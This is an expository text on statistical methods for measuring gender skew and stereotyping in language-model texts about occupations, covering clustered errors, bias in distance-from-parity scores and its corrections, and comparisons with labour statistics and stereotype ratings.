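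The multilevel model's assumption that occupations follow a single bell curve is doubtful for gender shares, because occupations often form two clumps, one nearly all women and the other nearly all men. Adding a term for whether the job has a female or male majority can help. The standard deviation between wordings is also very uncertain when there are only a few wordings. For a single average share, the cluster bootstrap is simpler and assumes less. The multilevel model is worth using when the researcher wants the variance components themselves, for instance to decide whether the next study needs more wordings or more occupations.

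### Is the list of occupations fixed or a sample?

Clustered standard errors make sense only if the occupations represent a wider set, and researchers disagree about whether they do. The disagreement is clearest when a test reads probabilities from the model instead of sampling texts. Lum and colleagues say the short next-word test has "no statistical uncertainty", while Miller treats the items in a test as draws from a much larger, unseen population. On Miller's view, reading probabilities removes the variance from sampling texts, but the average over n items still has a variance of Var(p)/n, where Var(p) is the variance of the probabilities across items.

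Suppose the true shares for 40 occupations have a standard deviation of 32 points. If the average is meant to describe only those 40 occupations, its error bar is zero. If they are treated as a sample from a larger set of occupations, the error bar has a half-width of about 10 points. Both results are correct for the same 40 numbers, because the average would stay the same if the test were rerun with the same prompts and model but would change if 40 other occupations were used.

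The best argument for treating the list of occupations as fixed is that researchers rarely draw occupations at random. They take them from an existing benchmark or pick the most lopsided jobs in labour statistics, and it is unclear what population such a list represents. A standard error cannot correct for a list that leaves out most kinds of work. Some lists also include every occupation of interest, as when a company uses a model to write advertisements for its own 40 job titles.

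However, few readers care about the 40 jobs themselves. If a paper concludes that a model "under-represents women", readers will apply this to jobs that were not on the list. An interval that treats the list as fixed does not apply to those jobs. The wider interval is at least a rough guide to how much the result might change with another list of the same kind, even if the population of jobs is not clearly defined.

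Keller and colleagues accommodate both views by defining two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary formula, which treats all answers as independent and ignores which question they belong to, gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

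The same is true of gender shares. In the example with 1,200 texts, the ordinary half-width of 2.8 points is wrong for both claims. The correct half-width is 2.2 points for the fixed list, where differences between occupations do not count as error, and 10.0 points for occupations in general.

| Claim | What counts as a sample | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes about women in half of its texts for these 40 jobs and this prompt | Texts | Enough texts per job |
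| It does so for jobs of this kind, with this prompt | Texts and occupations | Many occupations and a clustered interval |
| It does so for these 40 jobs, however users phrase the request | Texts and wordings | Many wordings, redrawn or modelled |
| It does so for jobs of this kind, however users phrase the request | Texts, occupations and wordings | Many of both, with an interval that covers both |

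The last two claims also depend on where the wordings come from. Ten paraphrases by one researcher usually resemble each other more than requests from ten users, so they can make the wording component look too small. Lum and colleagues suggest using collections of real chatbot conversations, whose prompts vary much more in phrasing, language and added detail.

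## Combining many occupations into one bias score

A study of 40 occupations gives 40 gender shares per model. That is too many to compare by eye across several models, so researchers average them into one score. Three such scores are common, and the choice among them can change which model ranks as least biased. One of them, distance from parity, is also too high on average when there are few texts per occupation, no matter how many occupations the study covers.

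### Three scores from the same shares

For occupation o, let mₒ be the share of texts about men, fₒ the share about women, and dₒ = mₒ − fₒ the difference. It runs from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), and a 70–30 split gives 0.4 or −0.4. Let sₒ be the share that matches the occupation's majority gender in the workforce and aₒ the share that goes against it. With O occupations, the scores used by Lum and colleagues are

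skew = (1/O) Σ dₒ

distance from parity = (1/O) Σ |dₒ|

stereotype score = (1/O) Σ (sₒ − aₒ)

In an occupation with a male majority, sₒ − aₒ equals dₒ. In one with a female majority it equals −dₒ.

The table shows four invented models and four occupations. Nurses and receptionists are mostly women, and carpenters and lawyers are mostly men. The occupation columns give the share of women in each model's texts.

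| Model | Nurse | Receptionist | Carpenter | Lawyer | Skew | Distance from parity | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 20% | 70% | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Model A writes only about women. Its stereotype score is zero, the same as that of the perfectly even model D, because it matches the majority in two occupations and goes against it in the other two. Model B follows the stereotype in every occupation and has no overall skew toward women or men. Distance from parity is the same for A and B, the greatest possible, even though A leaves men out and B assigns occupations by gender.

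Skew therefore suits a claim about under-representation, and the stereotype score suits a claim about stereotyping. Distance from parity reflects both under-representation and stereotyping. It is always at least as large as the absolute value of either of the other two scores, because positive and negative differences cannot cancel in it.

Model A's score of zero depends on the list having equal numbers of female-majority and male-majority occupations. With three female-majority occupations and one male-majority, its stereotype score would be (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Lum and colleagues avoid this by using 20 occupations of each kind.

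The three scores also pick different models as the least biased when applied to real ones. On the short next-word test, Lum and colleagues found that the least biased model was Llama-2 13B by distance from parity, Flan-PaLM L by skew and Flan-PaLM M by stereotype score. They counted the lowest value as the least biased even when it was negative. By that convention, model A, with a skew of −1, would count as the least biased on skew in any comparison. For a reader who cares about balance, the best skew is the one closest to zero.

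### The standard error of skew and stereotype score

Take the lawyer with 21 women in 30 texts again. The estimated share of men, p̂, is 0.3. Since the share of women is 1 − p̂, the difference is

d̂ = p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1 = −0.4

Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, and subtracting 1 leaves the variance alone. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, so Lum and colleagues estimate the variance of d̂ as

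σ̂² = 4p̂(1 − p̂)/n

For the lawyer this is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30 = 0.028, a standard error of 0.17.

Skew is the average of 40 such differences. If the texts are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs divided by 40²:

variance of skew = (1/O²) Σ σ̂ₒ²

With 30 texts per occupation and every share near one half, each σ̂² is 1/30. The variance of skew is then 1/1,200 and its standard error is 0.029, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06. With 64 texts the standard error is 0.020. The stereotype score has the same variance, because it only reverses the sign of some differences.

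A skew of 0.06 means only 53% men and 47% women, since each percentage point that shifts from women to men raises the difference by 0.02. These intervals treat the 40 occupations as fixed, so a claim about occupations in general needs much wider intervals.

### Occupations near 0 or 100%

The formulas assume that each d̂ roughly follows a normal distribution. Lum and colleagues justify this with the rule of thumb that a sample should contain at least ten texts of each gender. A sample of 30 texts meets this rule only if the occupation is fairly evenly split, and recent models seldom produce such even splits. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, GPT-4 gave more than 90% of its personas the same gender in 31 of 41 occupations. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, the share of the more common gender was 100% in the median occupation. Gemini 2.5 was more varied, but it still exceeded 90% in 20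 of the 41 occupations.

If 99% of the texts about an occupation are about one gender, a researcher would need 1,000 texts to expect ten about the other. With 30 texts, all of them are usually about the same gender, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the Wald interval has zero width.

A variance estimate of zero matters much less for an average over 40 occupations than for a single one, because estimates that are too high for other occupations offset it. The true variance for an occupation is 4p(1 − p)/n, and the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n times that, which is 3% too low with 30 texts. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the estimate removes this bias.

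The standard error of the whole score is zero only if every occupation is at 0 or 100%. Suppose all 1,200 texts match the stereotype. By the rule of three, the average share of texts going against it is below 0.25% with 95% confidence, so the true stereotype score lies between 0.995 and 1. The normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which is too narrow by only 0.005. It is far less accurate for distance from parity, where the error comes from occupations with about equal shares of women and men.

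### Why a balanced model does not score zero

A model that is equally likely to write about a woman or a man will rarely produce exactly 15 women in 30 texts. By chance, it might produce 17 for one occupation and 12 for the next. The surplus of women in the first partly offsets the surplus of men in the second when the skew is calculated. Distance from parity ignores the direction of each surplus, so it counts both as bias.

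The size of the effect follows from the folded normal distribution, which Lum and colleagues use for this score. Take a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and fold the part below zero over onto the positive side. The folded curve has the mean

σ√(2/π) exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its variance is μ² + σ² minus the square of this mean. Averaging those variances as before gives the variance of the distance from parity.

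For a balanced occupation, μ is 0 and the folded mean is 0.80σ. With 30 texts, σ is 0.183, so the expected value of |d̂| is 0.146, close to the 0.144 given by exact binomial probabilities. Lum and colleagues use the folded mean only to calculate the variance and do not subtract the excess from the score.

The next table gives the average distance from parity if every occupation has the same true split. The figures come from the binomial and folded normal formulas, not from any experiment.

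| True split | True score | 30 texts | 64 texts | 300 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 55–45 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 60–40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 70–30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90–10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Testing a perfectly balanced model with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations typically gives a score of 0.14, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.19, which excludes the true value of 0. Adding occupations makes this worse, because testing 400 would give a narrower interval around the same wrong score. Only adding texts for each occupation reduces the excess, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts per occupation.

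Scores from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. The same balanced model's score will fall by two thirds if the sample grows from 30 texts per occupation to 300. Lum and colleagues used 64 texts for the Flan-PaLM models and 30 for the others. That alone would give a perfectly balanced Flan-PaLM model an average advantage of 0.045 over another perfectly balanced model, about twice the standard error of the difference. Unlabelled texts also reduce the sample size. If the labelling rule drops a fifth of a balanced model's 30 texts per occupation, its score rises from 0.14 to 0.16.

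The inflation shrinks quickly as an occupation becomes more lopsided, because a sample from a model with a 90–10 split almost never leans the other way, so discarding the sign makes almost no difference. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations and men did in five, and the inflation is negligible for those 40. It may therefore have barely changed the scores of strongly stereotyping models in any of these studies, but it raises the scores of the most balanced models and so understates how much better they are.

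Some other summaries have the same flaw. *Generating the Modal Worker* reports the share of the more common gender, which is (1 + |d|)/2. For an evenly split occupation, this share would average 57% with 30 texts, but about 51% with the study's sample of at least 1,000 texts per occupation.

A count of exact ties errs in the opposite direction. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* reports the percentage of occupational groups with exactly equal numbers of women and men. After mitigation, 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's groups were tied and the other 68% had more women. A balanced model whose texts are independent would have ties in 16% of groups with 24 stories per group, 8% with 100 and 5% with 300, so collecting more stories would make it look more biased. The count also treats a 13–11 split the same as a 24–0 split.

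### The same error in other measures of inequality

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) described this problem in a different setting, three years before Lum and colleagues' study of bedtime stories and personas. It covers classifiers, such as spam filters, that are more accurate for some groups of people than for others. When there are dozens of groups, developers summarise the differences in a single number. The paper examines six such summaries, including the gap between the best and worst group, the average absolute deviation from the mean, and the variance between groups.

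All six come out too high on average. For the absolute deviation, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which for absolute values means that the average of |X| is at least as large as the absolute value of the average of X. For the variance, the excess has an exact formula. If Yₖ is the measured accuracy of group k, μₖ its true accuracy and σₖ the standard error, then for K groups

expected variance of the Yₖ = variance of the μₖ + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

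The second term is pure sampling noise, and it is there even if all groups have the same true accuracy.

In a simulation, the researchers divided 5,000 people evenly into groups, 1,000 times for each number of groups from 5 to 150. Every summary overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. With 150 groups, each has about 33 people, close to the 30 texts per occupation in many studies of gender shares. A developer who compares 40 language groups with 15 age groups could conclude that the model treats people less equally by language than by age, when the only difference is the size of the groups.

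They correct the observed variance by subtracting the estimated noise, (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ². The idea goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many medical or educational studies have long used it. In simulations with 100 groups, the corrected estimates centred on the true value whether or not the groups really differed.

Researchers studying segregation encountered the problem even earlier. The dissimilarity index, the most widely used measure of segregation, adds up the absolute differences between two groups' distributions over schools, neighbourhoods or occupations. Carrington and Troske (1997) showed in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units* that random allocation alone produces substantial unevenness when the units are small, and they modified two indexes to measure departure from randomness instead of departure from evenness.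 Mazza and Punzo (2015) proved in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections* that the dissimilarity index is never biased downward.

### A correction for gender shares

The correction is easiest for the square of the difference. The expected square of any estimate is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

expected d̂² = d² + 4p(1 − p)/n

The variance is unknown, but 4p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) estimates it without error on average. Subtracting it gives

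corrected d² = d̂² − 4p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Because 4p̂(1 − p̂) equals 1 − d̂², this simplifies to (n d̂² − 1)/(n − 1). For 30 texts the results are:

| Split in 30 texts | Observed difference | Its square | Corrected square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–15 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.034 |
| 18–12 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 21–9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.131 |
| 27–3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.628 |
| 30–0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The researcher averages the last column over all occupations. For a balanced model, the uncorrected squares average 0.033 and the corrected ones average zero, with a standard error of 0.008 for 40 occupations.

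The squared score gives more weight to large imbalances than distance from parity does. The average of d² equals the square of the skew, which measures under-representation, plus the variance of d between occupations, which measures how differently the model treats them. Model A's score of 1 comes entirely from skew, and model B's score of 1 comes entirely from variance. Model C's score is 0.38, with 0.09 from skew and 0.29 from variance.

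No formula completely removes the error from the absolute value, because an exactly unbiased estimate from n texts exists only for polynomials in p, and |2p − 1| has a kink at one half, so it is not a polynomial. *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* (Allen, Burgess and colleagues, 2014) tested two approximate corrections on simulated data. One repeatedly draws artificial data from the observed shares, measures how far the index rises, and subtracts that rise from the original value. The other uses the folded normal distribution to find the true difference most likely to have produced each observed difference.

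In the simulated setting closest to a study with 30 texts per occupation (50 units of about 30 people, with 35% in the minority), the results were:

| True index | Excess, uncorrected | After redrawing data | After folded normal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.382 | 0.020 | −0.001 | −0.006 |

Both methods work well when segregation is moderate, but when there is no segregation they remove less than half of the excess. The first method assumes that the error is the same at the observed value as at the true value, which is not true near zero. Neither method helped much with very small units and a small minority. For example, with units of 10 people, a 5% minority and a true index of 0.056, the measured index averaged 0.606, and the better correction lowered it only to 0.406.

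Allen and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether the data are compatible with no systematic segregation, and stopping there if they are. For gender shares, the researcher can add up n d̂² over the occupations. If the model is balanced in all 40 occupations, the sum is about 40 on average and exceeds 55.8 only 5% of the time. If the sum is below 55.8, the distance from parity could be entirely noise, although this does not prove that the model is balanced.

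### Negative estimates

The corrected estimate is negative for every split between 13–17 and 17–13, even though a squared difference cannot be negative. A balanced occupation produces such a split in 64% of samples. These negative estimates offset the positive ones from samples that are lopsided by chance. Replacing the negative estimates with zero before averaging would undo half of the correction, and the average for a balanced model would be 0.017 instead of zero.

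Researchers should average across occupations first and truncate only the final score, if at all. Lum, Zhang and Bower truncate their overall variance this way. With 40 occupations, truncation adds only about 0.003 to the score of a balanced model. Taking the square root to return to the original scale raises the average to 0.04, still far below the 0.18 it would be without the correction. Publishing the untruncated square as well lets others combine results from several studies without accumulating this error.

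A clearly negative average is a sign that the texts may not be independent. Claude's stories in the mitigation study are an example, with each of the 21 exact 12–12 splits contributing −0.043.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap keeps the error

A researcher might bootstrap an interval for the score by redrawing 30 texts with replacement from each occupation's 30. If the score is uncorrected, this adds more noise to the sampling noise it already contains. For example, if a balanced model happens to produce 18 women and 12 men for an occupation, the bootstrap treats 60% as the true share of women, and the resampled shares vary around 60%.

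Even the corrected formula fails here. It removes only the noise added by resampling, so the corrected values centre on the observed d̂², which is itself too large. For a balanced model with 30 texts, they centre on 0.033, as if no correction had been made.

Lum, Zhang and Bower solve this by subtracting both layers of noise from each resample, a method they call double correction. They tested it on 100 groups averaging 50 people each and counted how often, in 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

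| Groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal size, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups did not differ, the intervals from the first two methods never contained the true value. The double correction's intervals were slightly too wide in that case, and their coverage was close to 95% in the other cases.

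The choice of method changed a conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The classifier may still perform differently across groups, but some groups were too small for these data to show it (people over 85 made up 0.1% of the test data).

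For gender shares, the double-corrected value of a resample with difference d\* is

1 − (n/(n − 1))² (1 − d\*²)

The average of the resampled scores equals the corrected estimate from the original texts. The middle 95% of these scores then gives a confidence interval for this list of occupations.

### Comparing scores from samples of different sizes

US research on whether rich and poor families increasingly live apart shows how much sample size can distort a trend. Until 2000, the figures came from a census form that about one household in six received. A smaller survey then replaced it, and the average sample per neighbourhood fell from 250–300 households to 130–160. In *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?*, Reardon, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) corrected the estimates for the upward error from small samples. They found that segregation among families had risen after 2000, but only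 half as much as reported in earlier work, including some by two of the same researchers.

They had tried to prevent the problem by drawing equally large samples for every year. This did not work because they drew the samples from estimated income distributions, which already contained the extra noise from the smaller survey.

Researchers who have the generated texts can equalise sample sizes properly. To compare a model with 64 texts per occupation to one with 30, they can pick 30 of the 64 at random, without replacement, and compute the distance from parity from those. They can repeat this many times and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on which 30 texts were picked. Both models' scores will still be too high, but two equally biased models will no longer differ just because one had more texts. Picking with replacement would repeat the mistake made with the census data,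 because it would add the noise of a second draw to the noise of the first.

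## Comparing the shares with labour statistics and with stereotypes

Distance from parity compares a model's gender shares for every occupation with an even split. Researchers also compare them with the actual share of women in each job, or with the share people imagine. Whether the same texts look biased or fair can depend on which of these reference shares is used.

### One share, three verdicts

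Women held 40.0% of US management jobs in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Suppose a model writes 385 texts about a manager, and the manager is a woman in 154 of them (40%). The Wilson interval for that share is 35% to 45%. Suppose people rate "manager" at 5.5 on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), a rating that converts to 25% women.

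| Reference share | Women | Model minus reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | −10 points | Under-represents women |
| Labour statistics | 40% | 0 points | Matches the workforce |
| Stereotype ratings (invented) | 25% | +15 points | Less stereotyped than people's ratings |

A model that split its managers evenly would be fair by the first standard and would over-represent women by 10 points by the second.

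Kalhor and Bahrak compare the shares with an even split. Their prompts contain no information about gender, so they treat any departure from one half as "unexplained skew" that comes from the model. They accept that in some contexts a model may need to reflect the real distribution.

Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, describes the choice between an even split and a match with the workforce as a choice between neutrality and realism. An even split promotes equality but may be unrealistic, while a match with the workforce is accurate but could perpetuate existing inequalities. Kirk and colleagues say that models should not exaggerate the segregation of jobs by gender, but leave open whether they should reflect it or correct it. Gadhia and colleagues use labour data as a reference point but say that models need not match it.

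Stereotype ratings serve a different purpose, since none of these researchers want a model to match them. They help to show whether a model's pattern resembles what people believe about jobs more than it resembles the jobs themselves. The usual source is a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, whose ratings, as *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, reflect how Westerners perceive occupations. To turn them into shares, Chen and colleagues, in the study that labelled story characters by name, used

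male share = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

This conversion assumes that a rating of 7 means "no women at all" and that each step on the scale represents the same number of percentage points. If people avoid the ends of the scale, the converted shares will be too close to the middle. The order of the occupations is more trustworthy than the percentages, although Bas notes that perceptions may have changed since 2003.

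Some studies define "stereotype" by workforce statistics rather than by people's beliefs. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) labels a job "female-stereotype" if women make up at least 60% of its US workforce. The stereotype score of Lum and colleagues likewise depends on which gender is the majority in the workforce.

Stories can also be compared with other fiction. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which men made up 80.5% of the working characters in US prime-time television and family films. Women were 29.6% of the doctors on prime-time television, so a model that makes half its fictional doctors women is about 20 percentage points above that share.

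### How exact the labour figures are

The US labour shares come from the Current Population Survey, for which the government contacts about 60,000 households a month. They therefore have sampling error of their own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives this formula for a percentage p among y people:

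standard error = √[(α + βy)/y × p(100 − p)]

The values of α and β come from tables and depend on the kind of estimate. In the Bureau's example, 17.3% of 156 million employed people work part time, with a standard error of 0.119 points. A simple random sample would need about 100,000 workers, or one for every 1,550 employed people, to be this precise.

Applying the same ratio to single occupations gives a rough idea of their error. The table assumes a share of 50% women.

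| Workers in the occupation | Equivalent random sample in one month | 95% half-width, one month | 95% half-width, twelve independent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 32 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 100,000 | 65 | 12 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 646 | 3.9 points | 1.1 points |

Researchers normally use annual averages. The error of these averages should lie between the values in the last two columns, because the months are not independent. The survey interviews the same households several times over 16 months. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the Bureau gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as modelling.

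A comparison between a model and the workforce contains both errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE²(model) + SE²(reference))

Suppose a small occupation's labour share has a standard error of 5 points. With 75 texts split evenly between women and men, the model's share has a standard error of 5.8 points, and the difference between the two shares has a standard error of 7.6. With 10,000 texts, the model's standard error falls to 0.5 points, but that of the difference falls only to 5.0. Studies of gender shares usually treat the labour figure as exact, which is reasonable for nurses and managers but not for small trades.

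Researchers can now look up some of these errors in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' public database, which includes standard errors for survey estimates from January 2026 onwards, according to the Bureau's factsheet *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*. The Bureau generally uses 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors to each side, so researchers must widen them by about a fifth before comparing them with 95% intervals for a model. The Bureau also warns against using these standard errors to test changes between dates less than 17 months apart, because the samples overlap.

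The standard errors do not account for systematic errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates* lists several causes, including households that don't respond and people who cannot or will not give correct information. Kirk and colleagues point out that official figures also do not capture women's work in the home or the informal sector.

A larger error can arise when researchers match a job title to an official category. Gadhia and colleagues had to match 15 titles. They matched "scientist" to all life, physical and social science occupations, "engineer" to a group that includes architects, "teacher" to education, training and library occupations, and "entrepreneur" to "Managers, all other". If a model writes about a physicist when asked for a scientist, a category that includes psychologists is a poor benchmark for judging realism.

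The people in the prompt may also differ from those in the category. Gadhia and colleagues stated in each prompt whether the person had been to university, and a degree roughly doubled the odds that the model wrote about a woman. For an occupation where half the texts about people without a degree are about women, about 67% of the texts about people with a degree would be. The labour share for the occupation includes both groups in their actual proportions.

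Each labour statistic describes one country in one period. In Persian, the models tested by Kalhor and Bahrak gave mostly male names for people in engineering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no female names at all. Women make up about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran, according to UNESCO figures that Kalhor and Bahrak cite, though their share among working engineers could be quite different. The models' results may therefore look realistic by US standards but not by Iranian ones. Even in the US series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, and it says that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

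### Do models write about more women than the workforce contains?

Kirk and colleagues could not answer this question with their early comparison because, as in other early work, they stated the gender in the prompt and GPT-2 supplied the job. They therefore set the number of women themselves. They matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to US labour categories for 2019 and rescaled the results to the make-up of the workforce. GPT-2's shares were mostly close to the real ones. Its share of women averaged 8.7 percentage points above the labour data in jobs with less than 25% women, and 6.5 points below in jobs with more than 75% women.

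Kirk and colleagues say that GPT-2 shifts the skewed distribution of women and men across jobs towards parity. But part of this shift would appear whenever a model's shares didn't exactly match the labour statistics. If 5% of the workers in a job are women, a model's share can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so random errors raise the average share for such jobs, and they lower it for jobs where almost all workers are women.

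Later studies did not specify the characters' gender. Chen and colleagues had each model write 75 stories per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 58 of the 100 occupations, and men made up at least 80% in five. Lawyers and programmers were among the jobs that the models often portrayed as dominated by women.

The later version of the study, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, covers more models and occupations. The male share was below the labour figure in all ten models, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average. Against the stereotype ratings, the gap was 5.4 points larger for every model. The increase is the same for all ten because the average difference equals the model's average share minus the reference's average share. Changing the reference therefore moves every model by the same amount and cannot change which one ranks as having the most women. With a score based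 on absolute differences, changing the reference can move models by different amounts and change their order.

For their personas and biographies, Mickel and colleagues collected 100 texts per occupation and prompt. On average, the three models wrote about women more often than men, and women's share of the texts was higher than their share in the 2024 labour data. This was true in occupations with a male majority and in those with a female majority.

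The paper reports standard errors below 0.003 for every occupation and concludes that the shares can be estimated to the nearest percentage point. With 100 texts, however, the standard error at an even split is 0.05, or 5 points. A standard error of 0.003 would take almost 28,000 texts. The variance of a share from 100 texts is at most 0.0025, so the published numbers may be variances. The average over 63 occupations still has a standard error below 1 point for this list and these prompts, so the main finding holds. The shares for single occupations are much less certain than reported.

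The texts included more women but still described women and men differently, which a gender share cannot show, whatever reference it is compared with. Mickel and colleagues found this by comparing the words in texts about women and men in the same occupation. To get at least 100 texts for each gender, they needed about 1,000 per occupation and prompt on average, and they left out occupations where either gender had less than a tenth of the texts. Words such as "empathy", "yoga" and "advocate" were typical of women, and "sports" and "basketball" of men. The differences resembled those in texts where the prompt had stated the gender.

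The newest of these comparisons, by Gadhia and colleagues, tested OLMo 3, a small open model from 2025, against labour data for the same year. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would predict. The researchers chose the 15 jobs partly because of how the model had behaved in a trial, which could exaggerate the skew towards women, but nearly all of the 84 jobs on their longer list showed it too. They also cite a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon that found a skew towards women against Swiss labour statistics.

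Not every kind of text leans towards women. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), the prompts supplied personality traits instead of jobs, and male cues outweighed female ones by 0.61 to 0.39 on average. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* reports a male skew when models write media content in local languages.

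### Why the level and the ranking can differ

The level is the average share of women over all occupations, and the ranking is the order of the occupations from the lowest share of women to the highest. The level in a model's texts can be far above the level in the workforce even when the occupations rank in the usual order, with carpenters at one end and nurses at the other.

Researchers often compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of occupations:

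tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the share of women in an invented workforce and in texts from two invented models.

| | Carpenter | Manager | Nurse | Average | Tau with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 5% | 40% | 85% | 43% | – |
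| Model E | 30% | 80% | 99% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Model F | 50% | 35% | 45% | 43% | −0.33 |

Model E's texts have far too many women compared with the workforce, but the order of the occupations by share of women is exactly right. Raising all the shares doesn't change tau as long as no occupation overtakes another. Model F's texts have exactly the right number of women overall, but most of them are in the wrong jobs.

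Something like this seems to have happened between older and newer models. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, 82.0% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, were men, whereas the newer models wrote mostly about women. Yet both the older and the newer models ranked occupations in an order similar to the workforce's. Kirk and colleagues found a tau of 0.628 for the small GPT-2, and Chen and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.66 for their six models, although the designs and job lists differ too much for an exact comparison.

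Chen and colleagues also found that the models' rankings agreed more closely with the stereotype ratings than with labour data. Tau was 0.63 to 0.73 with the ratings, meaning that 81% to 87% of pairs of occupations were in the same order, compared with 77% to 83% for labour data. In the later version of the study, tau was higher with the ratings for all ten models, by 0.08 on average, though its values varied more (0.46 to 0.74 with the ratings and 0.34 to 0.66 with labour data).

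Bas reached the opposite conclusion with five OpenAI models. Each model read a sentence about a worker, such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets", and had to answer "male" or "female". All five were closer to labour statistics than to the stereotype ratings, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were further still from an even split. Bas used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a model's shares P and reference shares Q is

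D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

where the sum runs over women and men. It is zero if the shares are identical, and it depends on the level, not only on the order. Suppose a model gives 99% women for an occupation that has 90% in the workforce and 80% according to the converted ratings. The divergence is 0.07 from the workforce and 0.18 from the ratings. A lopsided model will be closer to whichever reference is more lopsided, even if it ranks the jobs exactly as people do. Bas also used different lists for the two references, with 316 occupations for labour data and 404 for the ratings. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, and neither settles whether models learn from beliefs or from facts about jobs.

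### Which findings hold up with 75 stories per occupation

If 60 of 75 stories about an occupation are about women, the observed share is 80% and its Wilson interval is 70% to 88%. The model clearly writes about women more often than men for this occupation, because a model that chose each equally often would write 60 or more stories about women in fewer than one batch in a million. It is unclear whether the true share is above 80%. An occupation with a true share of 75% has a 19% chance of reaching an 80% cutoff, and one with a true share of 85% has a 9% chance of missing it.

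The count of 58 occupations therefore depends partly on chance and partly on a definition that the paper leaves unclear. If Chen and colleagues pooled the stories from all six models, each occupation has 450 stories and the interval around 80% narrows to 76–83%. If they required 80% from every model separately, the count would tend to fall as they added models. In the later version, with more models and a slightly different list of occupations, the count was 35 of 106. A figure that drops from 58% to 33% of occupations between versions is far too unstable to quote as a property of language models in general.

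The finding that women are the majority overall is much more certain. Even at 65% women, the low end of the typical range in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, the confidence interval is about 59% to 71%, entirely above 50%. This interval allows for clustering by occupation, with an intraclass correlation of 0.4. It applies only to the one prompt in that study, but Mickel and colleagues found a female majority with two other prompts, and Gadhia and colleagues found more women than in the workforce with another.

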